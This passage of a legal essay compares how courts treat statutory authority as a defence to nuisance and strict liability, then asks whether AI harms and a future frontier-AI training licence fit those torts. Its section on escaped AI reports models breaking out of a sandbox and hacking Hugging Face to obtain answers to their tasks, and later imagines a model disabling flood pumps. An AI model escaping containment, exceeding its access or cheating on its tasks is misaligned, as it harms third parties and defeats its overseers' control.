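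The court unanimously adopted Sopinka's test ten years later, in Ryan v Victoria (1999), as the most predictable approach and the simplest to apply. A motorcyclist was crossing railway tracks in a city street when his front tyre caught in the flangeway, the gap beside a rail for train wheels. Regulations allowed a gap of 2.5 to 4.75 inches, and the railways had chosen one within that range but more than an inch wider than the minimum. They had also not fitted flange fillers, which became available after 1982. The court held them liable because the danger came from their own choices and was not the inevitable result of obeying the regulations.

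Ryan matters for any licence that permits a range of conduct, because complying with the licence does not show that the operator had to operate at the more harmful end of that range.

Sopinka's remark about expense also makes the Canadian test look stricter than the English one, but British Columbia's judges consider cost when they decide whether an alternative is practically feasible. His remark is consistent with that practice if a very high cost can rule out an alternative but an operator with two feasible methods cannot choose the more harmful one just to save money.

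### The Kenney Dam

In 1949 British Columbia passed an Act to attract an aluminium industry. Under a 1950 agreement with the province, the company now called Rio Tinto Alcan built the Kenney Dam, which holds back a 233-kilometre reservoir and diverts water from the Nechako River to generate power for smelting. The Act required the agreement to protect any fisheries the project would injure, but only as far as the government considered advisable. The first water licence limited how much water the company could store and divert, but did not require it to leave any particular flow in the river.

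Two First Nations, the Saik'uz and the Stellat'en, sued the company in 2011 over the damage to their fishing. The judge found that the company's control of the river had caused or materially contributed to the decline of the salmon and the white sturgeon. He held that the Aboriginal right to fish, which Canada's constitution protects, could support a claim in private nuisance, and that the First Nations had proved one. But he dismissed the claim against the company because it had built the dam to approved plans and run it within its licences.

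On appeal, the First Nations relied on Ryan. The current licence also set maximum amounts, so they argued that the company could obey it while diverting less water and releasing more into the river. The railways in Ryan lost the defence because they could have narrowed a gap, and the First Nations argued that the company should lose it too because it could have released more water. They said the judge should have decided whether the company could feasibly have avoided the harm while operating within the licence.

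The Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. Since a 1987 settlement, a technical committee has directed how much water the company releases. Both governments and the company have representatives on it, along with an independent expert. The company cannot change the flows by itself, whereas the railways in Ryan had sole control over the gap. The court added that the regulations in Ryan covered crossings across Canada, while this scheme was made for one dam. The province had also known from the start that the dam might harm fish, and had continued to authorise it once the harm was clear. The judges concluded that in these circumstances the question of feasible alternatives did not arise.

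In Sutherland v Vancouver International Airport Authority (2002), residents sued over noise from a new runway. Official documents, including the airport's lease, had fixed the runway's position, so the British Columbia Court of Appeal refused to consider whether a runway elsewhere would have been quieter. In Susan Heyes v South Coast BC Transportation Authority (2011), legislation let the authority decide how to build a rapid transit line, so the court did consider the alternatives. It upheld the defence because every way of building the line would have caused a nuisance.

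The committee's role is the company's strongest argument. An operator that must release a fixed amount of water in June cannot avoid the effects of releasing that amount, just as a landfill operator cannot avoid the smell of repairs that its permit requires. But the court also said that the 1987 settlement set minimum releases and did not prevent the company from releasing more, which is hard to reconcile with the court's conclusion that the company had no real discretion.

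The point about foresight is weaker. If a legislature knows that a dam will harm fish and permits it anyway, it has accepted some harm, but not necessarily more than the dam must cause. Parliament must have known that a refinery at Milford Haven would smell, yet Lord Wilberforce still required a comparison with the best feasible refinery. An English court would probably have asked how the fish would have fared if the company had protected them as far as was practicable when running the dam. The trial judge did consider some alternatives as a precaution, and found, for example, that building a water release facility into the dam would have been neither prudent nor practically feasible. But he also said that the company did not have to change its business practices to leave more water in the river, so long as it kept within its authorisations.

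The First Nations also argued that an authorisation that infringed their constitutional rights could not protect the company from their claim. The trial judge thought it would be unjust to take the defence away from a company that had invested billions of dollars in reliance on government authorisations, and said the First Nations' remedy lay against the governments. The appeal court agreed that the company kept its defence, but strengthened a declaration against the federal and provincial governments. The governments must consult the First Nations when government management of the river could harm the fishing right in a new way, and must manage the river consistently with the constitution.

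The First Nations then asked the Supreme Court of Canada to decide how the inevitability test applies to authorisations "that include mechanisms that could avoid the nuisance". The court refused leave to appeal on 10 October 2024 and ordered them to pay the company's costs (docket, *Jackie Thomas on her own behalf and on behalf of all members*, 2024). Refusing leave does not mean the court agreed with the decision below, so courts in other provinces could still apply Ryan to a licence like this one.

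### Australia: Burnie and Benning v Wong

Rylands is no longer a separate rule in Australia. The High Court, the country's highest court, absorbed it into negligence in Burnie Port Authority v General Jones (1994). Contractors extending a cold store in Tasmania were welding near cartons of flammable insulation, which caught fire. The building burned down, along with a large quantity of General Jones's frozen vegetables. The High Court recalled in 2025 that one of its main reasons for absorbing the rule was that "non-natural" use of land had no objective meaning, so judges were deciding case by case what seemed out of the ordinary.

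The port authority still had to pay, because the court held that anyone who brings something dangerous onto land owes the neighbours a duty of care and cannot discharge it by hiring a contractor. The authority was therefore responsible for the welders' carelessness. Fletcher would probably have won on the same basis, because the mill owners' contractors had been careless. But a neighbour cannot recover for an accident that was nobody's fault, even if the defendant has no statutory authority.

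The court had split three to two over that kind of accident in Benning v Wong (1969), a claim over gas that leaked from a company's pipes. The majority held that a claimant who relied on Rylands against a company with statutory authority had to prove negligence. Chief Justice Barwick and Justice Windeyer dissented. Burnie has since made the Rylands point academic, but Australian judges still use Benning as a guide to statutory authority in nuisance, and they quote the dissents as much as the majority. The two sides were close on nuisance. Justice Owen, in the majority, agreed that a body sued for creating a nuisance must show that it could not use its powers without creating one.

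Windeyer described two ways to establish the defence. A defendant can prove that the harm was inevitable or, if careful work would normally avoid the harm, that it did the work properly and with reasonable regard for other people. The second way would help a water company whose pipe burst because of a hidden flaw.

### The Sydney light rail

Transport for NSW, the public authority in Hunt Leather, told businesses in May 2015 how long construction outside their premises should last. A leather shop in George Street, in central Sydney, could expect about nine months of work, and a restaurant in Anzac Parade, in the suburb of Kensington, six to seven. The work overran by about 500 days outside the shop and by more than 800 outside the restaurant. Shop staff had to raise their voices over the machinery and cleaned dirt off the stock every day, and some complained of nosebleeds and asthma. The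 restaurant looked out on hoardings and barricades, and its customers could no longer park outside.

The main problem was pipes and cables under the roads. The authority had known about 67 of them in the shop's section before it signed the construction contract, and its contractor found another 55 while digging. At one point the authority had rated this risk "extreme", but it limited its advance work on pipes and cables to six key intersections. The contract also gave the contractor little reason to hurry, because it capped the contractor's total liability for staying too long in sections at A$7.5 million. Griffith, the claimants' engineering expert, said that once every section was about a month late, the contractor would do better to open up more sections and keep its workers busy.

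Griffith also worked out how long the job should have taken. The original programme allowed 28 working days to deal with pipes and cables in the shop's section. Because the section had 82 per cent more of these than the authority had known about, he increased the allowance to 51 days and adjusted the rest of the timetable. On his figures, the contractor had occupied the street outside the shop for 397 days too long, and the street outside the restaurant for 762 days too long.

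The trial judge awarded damages for those periods. The New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the award because Griffith had assumed that the authority could have found every pipe before work began. Nobody had proved that this was possible, or that looking for them would have been less disruptive. On 17 December 2025 the High Court of Australia unanimously restored the trial judge's award.

### How the judges explained the result

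The five judges disagreed about what makes an interference a nuisance, and this affected how much work the defence had to do.

Justices Gordon and Edelman started from Bramwell's judgment in Bamford v Turnley. On their view, someone who substantially interferes with a neighbour's ordinary use of land commits a nuisance if their own use is not "common and ordinary" for the area. If their use is common and ordinary, they commit a nuisance only if they fail to keep the interference to a reasonable minimum. They thought building a light railway in a street was not a common and ordinary use of a road, so the authority needed a defence from the first day of construction, even for work it did perfectly.

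They held that the defence succeeded in part. The legislation gave the authority power to develop light rail, and a regulation fixed the route along these streets. Together these impliedly authorised the nuisance that came simply from building a light railway there. But the authority had to use its power with reasonable care and in a way that reasonably minimised the interference. It had not proved that it did so during the extra 397 and 762 days, so it had no defence for those periods.

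Chief Justice Gageler did not accept that an unusual use of land is enough to establish nuisance. He would ask whether a normal person in the claimant's position could reasonably be required to put up with the interference without compensation. Where a public authority is building something for the public, he would ask whether the claimant has borne more than a fair share of the burden. City businesses have to tolerate roadworks for a while, so he saw no nuisance at first. The interference became a nuisance only when the work had gone on too long, and the authority had not shown that the interference after that point was inevitable.

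Gageler did not need a partial defence, because on his approach there was nothing to excuse in the early months. He also thought an authority could plan a project sensibly and still impose more on its neighbours than they should have to bear. He treated Griffith's timetable as a useful guide to when the burden became excessive. The claimants did not have to prove that better planning would have finished the work by then.

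The difference would matter more if a private company built a tramway without statutory authority. Under Gordon and Edelman's approach, the company would be liable for any substantial interference from the first day. Under Gageler's, it would be liable only once the interference became unreasonable. Gageler's approach treats a short disturbance more sensibly, but Gordon and Edelman's makes it easier to predict when liability starts and to see what the statute contributes.

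Justice Beech-Jones agreed with Gordon and Edelman about the test, which gave it a majority, but he regarded building a tramway in central Sydney as an ordinary use of a road. Trams had run along George Street until 1958. Justice Jagot agreed with Gageler that the test was reasonableness. She thought the interference had been unreasonable throughout, but limited the award to the extra days because of how the claimants had run their case.

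In the Hunt Leather case, Gordon and Edelman JJ expressly held that the statute excused the nuisance of building the line, and a future defendant will rely on that holding. The High Court of Australia's one-page public summary, *Hunt Leather Pty Ltd ACN 000745960 & Anor v Transport for NSW* (2025), describes the defence simply as unsuccessful, as does Foster (2025) in *HCA on private nuisance*, an email to other lawyers on the day of the judgment. That description is right for the days that the damages covered, but it leaves out the holding on construction.

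### The burden of proof

All five judges thought that the authority had to prove its defence. Gordon and Edelman added that a claimant must first identify what the defendant did wrong and offer some evidence, so that the defendant does not have to disprove every imaginable failure. Griffith's report met that requirement. The authority then had to show that it had acted reasonably, and it could not do so by criticising his report without calling evidence of its own.

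Jagot thought that the Court of Appeal had reversed the burden of proof by speculating that the contractor could not have found the pipes by digging at night and reopening the road in the morning. The authority had to prove this, she said, and only the authority knew why it had made its decisions. Beech-Jones said that if claimants had to prove how long a project should take, the largest and most disruptive projects would be the most expensive to challenge.

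Even when the authority bears the burden of proof, these claims are expensive to bring. The lead claimants could not afford to sue without a litigation funder, which was to receive 40 per cent of anything they won. The court held that they could not recover this commission as damages, because it was not a loss caused by injury to their land.

### Does a duty protect more than a power?

Transport for NSW argued that it had a duty to develop the light railway, not just a power, so the businesses could complain only of negligence. A Western Australian court had supported part of this argument in 2012, when it said that a body performing a statutory duty must show that it took reasonable care, but not that the nuisance was inevitable. Webster's propositions about burst mains make a similar distinction in England.

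The High Court of Australia did not decide what difference a duty would make, because the Act said that the authority "may" develop light rail, and Gordon and Edelman found no duty to do so. Jagot doubted that a duty would make much difference. If judges apply the inevitability test practically, harm is inevitable when nobody could have avoided it with reasonable care and skill. That leaves the burden of proof as the main possible difference. If a duty meant that claimants had to prove carelessness, the shopkeepers would face the problem that Jagot and Beech-Jones described, simply because the drafter wrote "shall" instead of "may".

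Legislatures can give wider protection. Under section 43A of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, some claims against public authorities fail unless the authority acted so unreasonably that no authority could have thought its conduct reasonable. The trial judge found that the light rail authority had not acted that unreasonably. But the section did not apply, because it covers only powers that people generally lack, and anyone can sign a construction contract. Gordon and Edelman's example of a complete defence was the Luna Park Site Act 1990, which protects an amusement park on Sydney Harbour, but no statute protected the light railway so clearly.

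### New Zealand: Smith v Fonterra

Michael Smith, a Māori elder and climate campaigner, sued seven large companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, over their greenhouse gas emissions. He alleged public nuisance, negligence and a new tort of damage to the climate system. The companies asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial. They argued, among other things, that Parliament had already dealt with emissions through the Climate Change Response Act 2002, which provides for national targets and an emissions trading scheme.

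In February 2024 the Supreme Court of New Zealand allowed all three claims to go to trial. It held that the climate legislation did not cover the whole subject and had not displaced the law of tort. The Resource Management Act 1991, which also regulated many of the same activities, provides that people who comply with it must still comply with other rules of law. The court did not decide whether any company had statutory authority for its emissions, or whether Smith could prove his case, which faces serious problems of causation.

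The companies argued that legislation had excluded the claim, which resembles the argument the sewerage company lost in the Manchester Ship Canal case. An emissions trading scheme makes companies pay for their emissions but does not compensate the people harmed, so it is weak evidence that Parliament meant to take away those people's claims. As in the Manchester Ship Canal case, the argument is stronger against injunctions, which might disrupt the national plan for emissions.

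New Zealand's Parliament has removed some rights to sue. People injured in accidents receive payments from a public scheme regardless of fault, and the legislation expressly bars them from suing for compensatory damages for those injuries. Parliament could also bar climate claims, but under the decision in Smith it would have to do so clearly.

### India: liability without exceptions

In December 1985 oleum, a corrosive form of sulphuric acid, leaked as a gas from a Shriram factory in Delhi. A year earlier, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people. The lawyer M C Mehta had already asked India's Supreme Court to deal with the danger from the Delhi factory, and the leak led the court to consider how far such companies should be liable.

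In M C Mehta v Union of India (1987), Chief Justice Bhagwati declined to apply Rylands. He said that a nineteenth-century rule did not meet the needs of a modern industrial economy, and that Indian courts should develop their own. He held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity is absolutely liable to everyone harmed by an accident in the course of it. The enterprise cannot escape liability by showing that it took care, or by relying on the exceptions to Rylands, which he had listed as including acts of God, acts of strangers and some cases of statutory authority. Unlike Rylands, the rule also protects workers inside the factory.

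One of Bhagwati's reasons applies directly to licensing. He said that if the state permits an enterprise to carry on a hazardous activity for profit, the law must presume that permission is conditional on the enterprise paying for any accidents as part of its overheads. The House of Lords in Allen had instead inferred immunity from permission. Neither inference is likely to reflect what legislators intended, but Bhagwati's puts the loss on the party that earns the profit and can insure against it.

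Bhagwati also said that compensation should rise with the size and capacity of the enterprise. This is harder to defend, because a family that loses its house has lost the same amount whoever owned the factory, and an insurer would struggle to price a liability that grows with its customer's wealth. The judgment did not define "hazardous", which leaves much the same uncertainty that led Australia to abandon Rylands.

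The court did not award compensation in Mehta itself, and some of its judges later doubted whether the new rule was binding. The court settled the question in Indian Council for Enviro-Legal Action v Union of India (1996), where it applied the rule to chemical companies that had polluted the soil and water around a village in Rajasthan. In Madhya Pradesh Electricity Board v Shail Kumari (2002), a cyclist died when he rode over a live wire that had fallen onto the road. The board blamed a stranger who had been stealing electricity from the line, but the court held the board liable without proof of negligence.

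### Comparing the systems

Courts in England, Canada and Australia agree on the basic rules for a continuing nuisance. Whether a statute authorises the harm depends on how the statute is interpreted, and the defendant must prove that the harm was unavoidable. The courts differ more over sudden accidents. Suppose an Act authorises a chemical plant, contains no nuisance clause and does not mention compensation. The operator takes proper care and uses competent contractors.

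| Country | The plant explodes and wrecks a neighbour's house | The plant is noisier than it needs to be |
|---|---|---|
| England | Probably not liable, because of the burst-main cases | Liable for the avoidable noise |
| Canada | Liable unless it proves that it was practically impossible to avoid the harm | Liable if a quieter method was practically feasible |
| Australia | Not liable without negligence | Liable for the avoidable noise |
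| India | Liable, with no defence of statutory authority | Mehta does not apply, so courts start from the ordinary law of nuisance |

New Zealand is not in the table because Smith v Fonterra did not concern either situation.

Canada's approach to explosions comes from Tock, where the court applied nuisance law to a flood from a single blocked sewer. English judges would probably have treated the flood as an escape and asked whether the board had been negligent. Canada therefore comes closer to applying one test to both noise and accidents, which is easier to justify than the English distinction between them.

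The noise column would change if the operator's licence set a maximum noise level and the plant stayed below it. Under Ryan and Hunt Leather, the operator would still have to show that the plant could not reasonably have been quieter. Under the Kenney Dam decision, it might not have to show this if the legislature had made the scheme for this particular plant, foreseen the noise and given someone else control over how the plant ran.

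## AI harms that could reach these torts, and what present AI laws authorise

An AI developer needs the defence of statutory authority only if it would otherwise be liable in tort. Neither nuisance nor the rule in Rylands v Fletcher would give victims a claim for most of the harms people fear from AI.

English lawyers have mostly analysed AI harms under areas of law other than nuisance and Rylands. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that existing law can generally deal with these harms, chiefly through contract and negligence. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, lists the areas of law the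 statement covers, and neither nuisance nor Rylands is among them.

The statement offers little to a victim who cannot prove fault. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it probably covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had been less confident a year earlier. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its warning that an autonomous system might cause harm for which "no natural or legal person is liable". The Commission's paper made no proposals, but it did discuss treating AI systems as legal persons, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. For a victim who cannot prove fault, Rylands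 is the obvious common law rule to try, because it does not depend on fault.

### Noise, fumes and fuel at a data centre

Developers train AI models in data centres, which need constant cooling and often have diesel generators in case the mains supply fails. A householder kept awake by excessive noise from the cooling fans has an ordinary nuisance claim, whether or not the computers are training AI. Her claim is much like those over the Barton power station and the Mogden sewage works. She would normally sue the company that runs the building, which may not be the developer, since developers often rent computing capacity.

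Rylands does not cover a continuing hum, but it may cover a leaking fuel tank. In the Privy Council's *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* (2026), about 24,000 gallons of petrol had escaped from a service station in Nassau, and the owner of a house across the road said it had contaminated her land. The company argued that service stations are commonplace. Lord Leggatt replied that the rule applies to an activity that is specialised (only a small proportion of people carry it on) and exceptionally dangerous if something escapes. He called storing petroleum products in substantial quantities a classic example. The case went back to the trial court because nobody had properly decided whether the petrol had reached her land.

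On that reasoning, the operator of a data centre with large diesel tanks is strictly liable if they leak into a neighbour's well. This is probably the strongest Rylands claim against the AI industry today, although the harm would come from stored fuel rather than AI. A fire in the data centre's batteries would be harder to fit within the rule. In Gore v Stannard (2012), a fire involving about 3,000 tyres damaged the premises next door, and the claim failed partly because the fire had escaped, not the tyres. Lord Leggatt remarked that some people might find this distinction too subtle.

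English judges have room to adopt Lord Leggatt's test. They do not have to follow a Privy Council decision on an appeal from the Bahamas, and they remain bound by Transco. But the law lords in Transco disagreed about whether an activity must be unusual for its time and place as well as dangerous, and did not need to settle the point.

### An AI system that gets out

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and reached the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to problems they had been set. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) cites a report suggesting that about 1,200 AI agents were working together at the height of the attack. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes other incidents in which models from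 Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

Under English law, Hugging Face could not have sued in nuisance or under Rylands, because the attack did not damage land. But if an escaped system took control of a reservoir's sluices and flooded a farm, much of the Rylands rule would fit. Training frontier models is a specialised activity, because very few companies do it, and a system that can attack industrial controls is exceptionally dangerous if it escapes. The farmer would also have to show that this type of damage was foreseeable, which is easier now than it was before July 2026.

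The developer does not need to own the land to be liable. Rubis was responsible even though it had let its service station to a tenant who owned the petrol, because the lease required the tenant to stock Rubis's fuel and gave Rubis a high degree of control over the tanks. A landowner who merely permits a dangerous activity is not liable. If a developer trains a model on rented computers, the developer is therefore the obvious defendant. The owner of the data centre would be liable only if it had similar control over what ran there and how it was secured.

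The claim would probably still fail. Lord Leggatt described the rule as protecting people from physical damage caused by "a tangible thing which escapes from land". A program that copies itself onto another computer does not fit that description. The water that floods the farm fits it, but the developer did not bring that water to the reservoir.

The farmer could answer that judges have applied the rule to things other than solids and liquids. In National Telephone Co v Baker (1893), the court was prepared to apply it to electric current that leaked from a tramway and disturbed telephone lines, although the tramway's operator won because it had statutory authority. Lord Leggatt also based the rule on risk, reasoning that someone who creates an exceptional danger for their own purposes should pay for the harm if it materialises. That reasoning applies to software as well as petrol. But he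 accepted that Lord Goff may have been right to leave new strict liability to the legislature. A judge would also have to extend the rule considerably to cover this flood.

The UK Human Rights Blog also doubts that judges would create a new strict liability for escaped AI, but for a different reason. It expects negligence to cover most incidents, with trespass to goods perhaps filling some of the gaps. That reason is less convincing after Rubis. Lord Leggatt, following Lord Walker in Transco, said that being able to sue in negligence does not make strict liability unnecessary, because proving carelessness takes expert evidence and the defendant usually has far more knowledge and money. A farmer trying to show what went wrong inside an AI laboratory would find this especially difficult.

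Trespass to goods would be hard to establish against a developer whose system escapes by accident, because the developer did not intend to interfere with anybody's computer. The High Court found Saudi Arabia liable in a 2026 case over spyware on a government critic's phones, but that infection was deliberate. Trespass to land also requires an intentional act, so it would not help the farmer.

A nuisance claim would not help the farmer much more, because the interference was a single event and did not come from the developer's land. The farmer might sue the reservoir's owner under Rylands, but the owner would argue that an outsider's interference caused the flood. The developer could not make the same argument about its own system, because the system is not a legal person and so can hardly count as a third party.

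That leaves negligence. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

### Misuse of a released model

If a criminal uses a released model to break into a waterworks and flood a street, the owners of the flooded houses have no claim against the developer in either tort. The developer released the model deliberately, so it did not escape. The criminal's act would also be a defence under Rylands, and the developer does not create a nuisance merely by supplying a tool to somebody who uses it to create one.

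The taskforce reached a similar result for negligence by comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for a stabbing. A developer might be liable if the model was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Liability would require more extreme facts the more general-purpose the model was.

Theft is closer to Rylands. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from the developer's computers and uses them to cause the same flood. Something dangerous has left the premises without the developer's consent. But the thief is still a third party, and the copied numbers are still not a tangible thing. The householders would do better to argue that the developer's security was careless. A similar argument succeeded against the gas company in Edmonton.

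### Injuries and financial losses

Someone injured by an AI-controlled machine cannot sue for the injury in nuisance or, on the view taken in Transco, under Rylands. In Rubis, Lord Leggatt doubted the Transco view, using the example of Aberfan, where a tip of colliery waste buried a Welsh school and a row of houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. On that view, Rylands would allow the school's owner to recover for the building without proving negligence, but would not allow the children's families to recover for their deaths. He thought it unjust to place "more value on real property than on human life", but left the question open because Ms Russell was claiming only for her property.

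The legal scholar Richard Buckley argued in the New Law Journal that the judgment could weaken the rule's link to nuisance and revive strict liability where negligence is very hard to prove. If English courts allow claims for personal injury under Rylands, the rule will matter much more in a disaster, since deaths are likely to be the worst of the harm. Victims of an escaped AI system would still have to show that something tangible escaped.

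Purely financial loss falls outside both torts. In Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute (1966), auctioneers sued a laboratory over a virus that had allegedly escaped, infected cattle and closed the local markets. They lost because they had no interest in any land that the virus could damage. A bank that loses a day's business when an escaped AI system disables its payment provider would be in the same position. A café beside a noisy data centre would have a stronger claim because, like the Sydney leather shop, it loses trade through interference with its own premises.

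### Data centres with a development consent order

Of these harms, only noise from data centres clearly fits nuisance, and Parliament already offers operators a way to obtain statutory authority for it. Until January 2026, even the largest data centres went through the ordinary planning system, as Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime* explains. *The Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (UK Government, 2026) then added data centres to the business and commercial projects that can use the Planning Act 2008. In the Lords debate on the draft regulations (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the minister described data centres as essential infrastructure and mentioned AI development.

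The new route is optional. A developer that wants to use it asks the Secretary of State for a direction under section 35 of the Act and, if it gets one, applies for a development consent order instead of planning permission. TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year* adds that, once another reform takes effect, developers of other major projects will be able to apply to leave the regime.

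The choice between planning permission and a development consent order affects the neighbours' rights. Suppose two companies build identical data centres, each as quiet as a data centre of that size can be. The first company has planning permission, which gives it no defence if the noise is a nuisance. The second has a development consent order, so section 158 normally protects it and the neighbours get only compensation under section 152. An environmental permit for the first company's generators would not improve its position, for the same reasons that Biffa lost.

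An order for a data centre authorises a building and its use, but not the behaviour of every program that runs inside. If a system trained there escaped and opened the sluices, that would not be the inevitable result of running a data centre. Section 158 also provides no defence to negligence, which would be the farmer's main claim.

Ashfords' *Data centres take a further step* (December 2025) discusses when the first order for a data centre might appear, which suggests that none had yet been made. A lawyer advising on a particular site should therefore check whether it has an order and, if so, whether the order excludes the defence.

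### What present AI laws permit

None of the main AI laws in force gives a developer permission to train a model. The table compares how these laws and the main AI bills regulate developers, as of December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Does it license training? | What it provides on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No, it imposes duties | Preserves liability for damage from supervised testing |
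| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it imposes duties | Civil penalties, which the state attorney general can seek |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, it imposes duties | Civil penalties, which the state attorney general can seek |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Pending | No, it would impose duties | Part of a package that would override some state laws |
| US Senate draft | Under negotiation | No, but the government could block unsafe models | A duty of care |
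| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US Congress | Pending | It comes closest, with a pause followed by official approval | Prison terms and the dissolution of companies |
| United Kingdom | No AI bill | No | The existing law of contract and tort |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce observed that the Act does not address liability in private law. However, Article 57 contains a saving clause for one kind of official permission, the "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. Participants avoid administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they "shall remain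 liable" under ordinary liability law for damage to third parties.

The EU deals with compensation mainly through separate legislation. Its revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, though courts can order developers to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The European Commission withdrew a wider proposal on AI liability in 2025.

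SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A developer that complies can keep training models only because nothing forbids it. John Rylands was also free to build his reservoir, but he was still liable when it flooded Fletcher's mine. A developer might use its compliance as evidence that it took care, but neither Act authorises it to harm anyone.

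The House package follows the same pattern. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June 2026 draft, under which the largest developers would have to hire independent auditors every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Damage from a flooded farm would be far below that threshold. The sponsors later split the draft into several bills, and its safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act.

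The Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft combines a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies. If the government decides not to block a model, it has only declined to forbid the model, not authorised it. The duty of care also suggests that the drafters expect companies to answer for the harm they cause.

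The bill closest to a frontier AI licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had made safety rules. Accounts differ on what the department would approve. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that developers would need approval before deployment, while *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes permits for any work on advanced AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison but does not mention claims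 by people harmed by an approved system.

American developers would be more likely to rely on regulatory compliance or preemption than on statutory authority. In most states, obeying a safety statute is evidence of care but not a complete defence to a negligence claim. Preemption is more powerful, because a federal statute can displace state law, including tort claims if its wording is wide enough. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the House package would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. It would preserve state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. Judges make most tort law, so developers and victims would probably dispute whether the package overrides or preserves it.

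China controls the release of AI more directly than its training. Its 2023 rules require some public generative AI services to pass a security assessment, but do not require a company to hold a licence just to train a model. The British government announced plans for AI legislation in 2024 but has not introduced a bill. A British developer therefore has no statute to rely on for training a model, although it can obtain statutory authority for the noise of its data centre.

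## Would a licence to train frontier AI bar strict-liability claims?

If Parliament passed a licensing Act, its wording would decide whether neighbours could still sue without proving carelessness. To compare different wordings, suppose a company is training a model at its own data centre, next to a low-lying industrial estate. During training, the model gets out of its test environment, reaches the controls of the estate's flood pumps and switches them off, and the estate floods. The damage to land and buildings comes to £40 million, and injured people lose £15 million. Businesses elsewhere, whose premises stayed dry, lose £60 million of trade because their suppliers have stopped work.

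This example assumes that the company took every feasible precaution. It also assumes that a court would accept that something dangerous escaped from the company's land, although software is not tangible, and that the rest of the rule in Rylands v Fletcher is satisfied. With no licensing Act, the owners of the estate would then recover their £40 million. On the view taken in Transco, the injured people would recover nothing under Rylands. The other businesses' claims would fail for the same reason as the auctioneers' claim in the foot-and-mouth case. If the company had been careless, the injured people could also sue in negligence, which would bring the total recovered to £55 million. Either way, the other businesses would normally bear their own £60 million loss.

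So at most £40 million of the £115 million depends on strict liability, and six versions of the Act would treat that sum differently.

### A bare licence and a safety condition

The first version is the shortest: "No person may train a frontier AI model except under a licence granted by the Secretary of State."

An English court would almost certainly treat this licence like Biffa's waste permit, which gave no defence to nuisance. Nuclear site licences give no defence either. The AI clause forbids training and lets a minister lift the ban, but it does not mention the neighbours' rights. Under the principle of legality, the neighbours therefore keep those rights, and the owners would recover their £40 million.

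The company might point out that drafters often write that a licence "authorises" its holder to do something. If the word only means that the holder commits no criminal offence, it is too general to remove a neighbour's claim, but a careful drafter would avoid using it. The company might also argue that training becomes an ordinary use of land once the government has approved it. That argument could easily backfire, since a licence that Parliament requires from a handful of companies because their work is dangerous is better evidence that the work is exceptional.

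The second version adds a condition: "No person may train a frontier AI model except under a licence, and every licensee must keep the public safe from the model."

This helps the owners further. Under the rule in Attorney General v Leeds, a body that Parliament allows to act only if it causes no nuisance cannot plead that avoiding one was impossible. The company could object that "the public" and "safe" concern bodily injury, not damage to warehouses. Even if a judge agreed, the clause would not authorise a flood, so the owners would win as they did under the first version.

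The owners should, however, base their claim on Rylands rather than on the breach of the condition. Mr Marcic lost because his claim depended on a duty that only the regulator could enforce. A Rylands claim does not depend on the licensing Act, so the owners need to mention the condition only if the company pleads statutory authority.

In practice a drafter would probably soften the condition by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". Leeds would then be a less exact precedent, because Parliament would have accepted that some risk remains. The owners would still be highly likely to win, but no longer almost certain to. Lord Justice Carnwath held in Barr v Biffa that a condition against serious smells did not authorise lesser ones. Similarly, a condition that requires a company to reduce a risk does not authorise the remaining risk.

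### A named site and a national laboratory

The third version names the project: "Marsh Computing Ltd may build a data centre on the land shown on the deposited plans and train frontier AI models there."

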